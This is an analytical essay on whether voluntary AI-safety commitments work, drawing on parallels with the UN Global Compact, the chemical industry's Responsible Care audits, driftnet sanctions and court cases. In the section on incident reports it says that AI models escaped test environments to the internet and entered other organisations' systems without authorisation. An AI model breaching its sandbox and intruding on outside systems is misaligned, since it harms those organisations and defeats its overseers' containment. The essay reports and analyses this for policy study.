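Reporting rules produced reports when there was a deadline and it was easy to see who had missed it. Members of the UN Global Compact for business filed far more often once its office began to delist companies. Banks set targets when their alliance's deadlines fell due, and AI companies published safety frameworks around the Paris deadline. Reports seldom led to expensive changes in conduct unless readers could act on them. Among publicly traded members of the UN Global Compact, well-known consumer brands did better, probably because their customers could buy from other companies.

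This kind of rule suits an industry with so few members, but the reports' contents are harder to use. A customer can't tell from a safety framework whether the company ran its tests well. Some information should also stay private, since a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them.

Incident reports avoid part of this difficulty, because people can recognise an intrusion without an agreed test for danger. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents too. In October the government's AI task force told companies to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated"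 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

A company that searches its logs carefully will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, so it will appear less safe. A reporting rule therefore has to punish concealment more heavily than the incidents themselves, but the Accord has no penalty for either.

Pledge tracking worked poorly for refugees, partly because the pledgers assess their own progress. AI has better trackers in this respect, because METR, the Future of Life Institute and academic researchers, rather than the companies themselves, compare the companies' documents with their promises.

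These trackers are hard to maintain because the promises keep changing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, is at least the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth since 24 February 2026. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, so a patient reader can follow the changes. Frequent revision is sensible in a field that moves this fast, but it also lets a company avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it has to be kept. Trackers could reduce the problem by scoring each company against the text in force a year earlier as well as the current one.

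### The UN's name

Members of the UN Global Compact for business were more willing than other companies to answer accusations in public, and Thrall attributes this to the UN's name. The name presumably helps only if the audience respects the UN. Belgium's prime minister lost his coalition over a UN text that many voters disliked.

Frontier AI companies have little to gain from association with the UN while the US government, under which most of them operate, rejects a UN role. Association with the White House is more valuable to them. Its Accord might work in the way Thrall describes, because a signatory can present a model's escape from a test environment as a lapse in an otherwise serious effort. If so, companies may disclose more incidents, which would be useful even if they didn't prevent more of them.

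### Outside audits and the chemical industry

People who favour outside audits often cite Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme. The industry's trade association started the programme in 1988, after the disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, partly to improve the industry's image and partly because it expected stricter laws. Every member had to take part, but companies assessed their own progress, and by 2000 the association had never expelled one for falling short.

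In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox published research on Responsible Care which, in Berliner and Prakash's summary, suggests that members did little for the environment beyond what they would have done anyway. Lenox thought the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when he presented further work that year, an industry representative pointed out that the UN's Johannesburg summit had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative.

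From 2005 the association required its members to be audited every three years by accredited outside firms. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that the audits had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Berliner and Prakash had reported that members began to pollute less than non-members after the audits started, and they treated this as evidence that monitoring works, but they relied on a draft of the study that had reached a different conclusion. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

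Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft contains a likely reason. The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but the certificate set no limit on emissions, so a plant could pass without reducing them. Government rules also covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 percent in 1988, so the audits may have had little left to add.

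Audits have a better but still mixed record elsewhere. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a yearly audit of each certified facility. Thrall cites research by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, who found that certified facilities were more likely to comply with domestic environmental law. Other researchers found no improvement, and facilities that seek certification may already be better run.

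Auditing frontier AI companies is affordable because there are so few of them, and audits are the obvious remedy for conduct that outsiders can't see. But without agreed tests for danger, AI auditors may end up certifying procedures rather than safety, as the chemical industry's auditors did.

### The Accord's auditor clause, step by step

The Accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's internal controls work. Suppose a signatory hires an audit firm on 30 December 2026. In January the company adopts its minimum standards, including a rule that a model under test must have no route to the internet. In the spring the auditor samples 40 test environments and finds that three are connected to the internet. It tells the independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure under the Accord that the company fixes such faults. The company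 closes the three connections and releases its next model on schedule.

This would be an improvement. The auditor found a fault that nobody outside the company could have seen, and the directors learned of it without relying on its executives. An internet connection is also much easier to check than a management system.

The other controls are harder to audit because they have to cover a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and the risk that it helps someone make biological or chemical weapons. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the evaluations it promised, but could not say with much confidence whether the model had passed a meaningful test.

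An auditor also has a reason to avoid offending a company that pays it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, calls for independent auditors with deep and timely access, and devotes an appendix to the risks of having the audited company pay. The small number of companies makes this worse, because with six signatories, an auditor that offends one could lose a sixth of the market that the Accord creates.

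The Accord specifies no consequence for a bad audit report, and its published terms do not require that anyone outside the company see the result. California's SB 53 offers one way to add a consequence without a new federal law. If a company included the audit in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow, the state's attorney general could seek penalties for skipping the audit. Company lawyers may prefer to leave the audit out for that reason.

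### Money and market access

Trade sanctions made the driftnet moratorium effective, and World Bank grants helped host countries accept reforms they could not have funded themselves. Sanctions worked only when outsiders could see a breach and a government was willing to act on it. The United States, for example, was reluctant to act against Italy.

Governments also have leverage over AI companies. The US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend a model within days in June 2026, and the EU can fine developers that want to sell in its market. But in 1991 the United States was threatening other countries' fleets, whereas most leading AI developers are American, so Washington would have to punish its own companies in an industry whose growth it treats as a national priority. Japan's driftnet industry was tiny compared with the AI industry. The EU is more willing to regulate, but it has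 been postponing parts of its own AI Act.

Paying companies to comply is less promising. The World Bank's refugee window committed an average of about $260 million per country over its first three cycles. That amount matters to a poor country's health ministry, but a frontier AI company would be unlikely to give up a model for it.

### A pause pledge under competition

Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B when A's new model crosses a danger threshold, and A needs six months to build adequate safeguards. Under a pledge like Anthropic's from 2023, A stops for six months and ends up four months behind B, which has promised nothing. Anthropic's 2026 wording makes a delay depend on leading the field. On a plain reading, that condition would lapse after two months, when B catches up, with four months of safety work still to do.

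Now suppose A and B agree to pause together, but B keeps training in secret and A finds out after three months. A resumes at once, but B, which was two months behind, is now one month ahead. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the injured state can retaliate and cancel the cheater's gains. Here A can only resume training, which doesn't remove B's lead. A state therefore gains by cheating unless someone else penalizes it, and it gains more the longer the cheating stays hidden.

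The driftnet fleets faced less of this problem. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had the same deadline and faced the same American threat, so none had much reason to fear losing its catch to the others. Patrols could also see boats that were still fishing. An equivalent for AI would need a common start date and some way to verify that large training runs had stopped. It would probably also need a government's approval, because rivals that agree to hold back a product raise the antitrust suspicion that unsettled the banks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without regulators.

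Even without rivals, a pause pledge is weaker when the tests for triggering it are unsettled. Anthropic's earlier pledge took effect once a model passed a threshold. Employees of the company that would have to pause judge whether a model has passed, and they can decide that a borderline result falls short. This is a fair argument for the flexible approach that Anthropic has adopted, but that approach gives the same employees even more discretion.

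Anthropic offers more disclosure in place of the old pledge. Anthropic (2026) said that the rewritten policy would make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and the version in force since July 2026 has rules for choosing outside reviewers of its risk reports and giving them access. Outside reviewers can reveal that a company is taking a risk but have no power to stop it.

### Promises in court

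Judges used the UN Guiding Principles in the Yves Rocher case and in the first Shell ruling. In both cases, the claimants could already sue under a binding but open-ended rule. The order against Shell failed on appeal largely because the judges found no agreed figure for how much the company should cut its emissions.

American negligence law can similarly give voluntary promises legal weight. A court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and a precaution that most frontier developers have promised to take is evidence of what is reasonable. A court can also order a company to hand over internal documents, which can reveal hidden conduct. But a claimant normally has to be injured before suing, and a judge who wanted to define a safe model would have the same trouble setting a number as the judges in the Shell case.

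Courts are also slow compared with the AI industry. Yves Rocher's subsidiary dismissed its workers in 2018, and no court awarded them damages until 2026. Leading AI companies now replace their models several times a year.

### Turning promises into law

Hardening, the process by which voluntary commitments become law, took the UN Guiding Principles further than any other mechanism. It required a procedure that courts could apply and outside pressure, which in France came from the Rana Plaza disaster and a four-year campaign. AI companies' promises have hardened faster. California's law on AI safety frameworks took effect 27 months after Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, while France passed its law almost six years after the Guiding Principles were adopted.

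*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the companies' frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The claim is too strong for the AI Act as a whole, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before any such framework existed, but it fits the Act's later code of practice for general-purpose models better.

The lack of agreed tests limits what lawmakers can copy into law. California requires a company to have thresholds but lets it choose them, so the statute makes the companies' own procedure binding without limiting how much risk is acceptable. Governments can also soften a law when they worry about competitiveness, as the EU did with its due diligence directive, and that worry is stronger for AI than for clothing or cocoa.

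### Do voluntary promises delay regulation or prepare it?

Experiments provide the best evidence that voluntary promises delay laws. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, asked voters, activists and government officials about their support for strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described what companies were doing voluntarily and asked again. Even modest voluntary measures reduced support for the strict rules in all three groups.

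The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each did. Malhotra (2019) reports simulations in which the side favouring regulation won 68 percent of the time when companies did nothing. It won 16 percent of the time when the whole industry made a weak effort, such as packaging with 30 percent recycled content, and 4 percent when the whole industry made a serious effort, such as packaging with 70 percent.

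By that measure, a broad and undemanding accord is a good way to discourage legislation. Stan quotes Zuckerberg describing the White House Accord as one that "the whole industry could come to", but Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign it. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to packaging rules, and a public that has read about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems may be harder to reassure.

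Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found something closer to the opposite. In two experiments, announcements that companies were changing their practices could increase public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics. The two results are compatible because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies had already adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about stricter rules. A company's promise may therefore increase support for a law that requires the same thing but reduce support for a stricter one.

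In the United States, California has made the companies' frameworks a legal duty, but Congress has passed no such law so far. The promises may not be the reason Congress hasn't acted, since it might have failed to act without them and the current administration opposes most new rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

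Responsible Care is a longer test. The chemical industry started the program partly because it expected stricter laws. The laws came anyway, though nobody knows whether they would have come sooner without it. A theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* suggests that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

Germany limited the delay by warning large companies in 2016 that it would consider a law if too few of them carried out human rights due diligence by 2020. The voluntary phase probably delayed legislation by a few years, but its poor result gave parliament a strong case for the 2021 act. The Accord also sets deadlines, but the White House has not said what it will do if the companies miss them.
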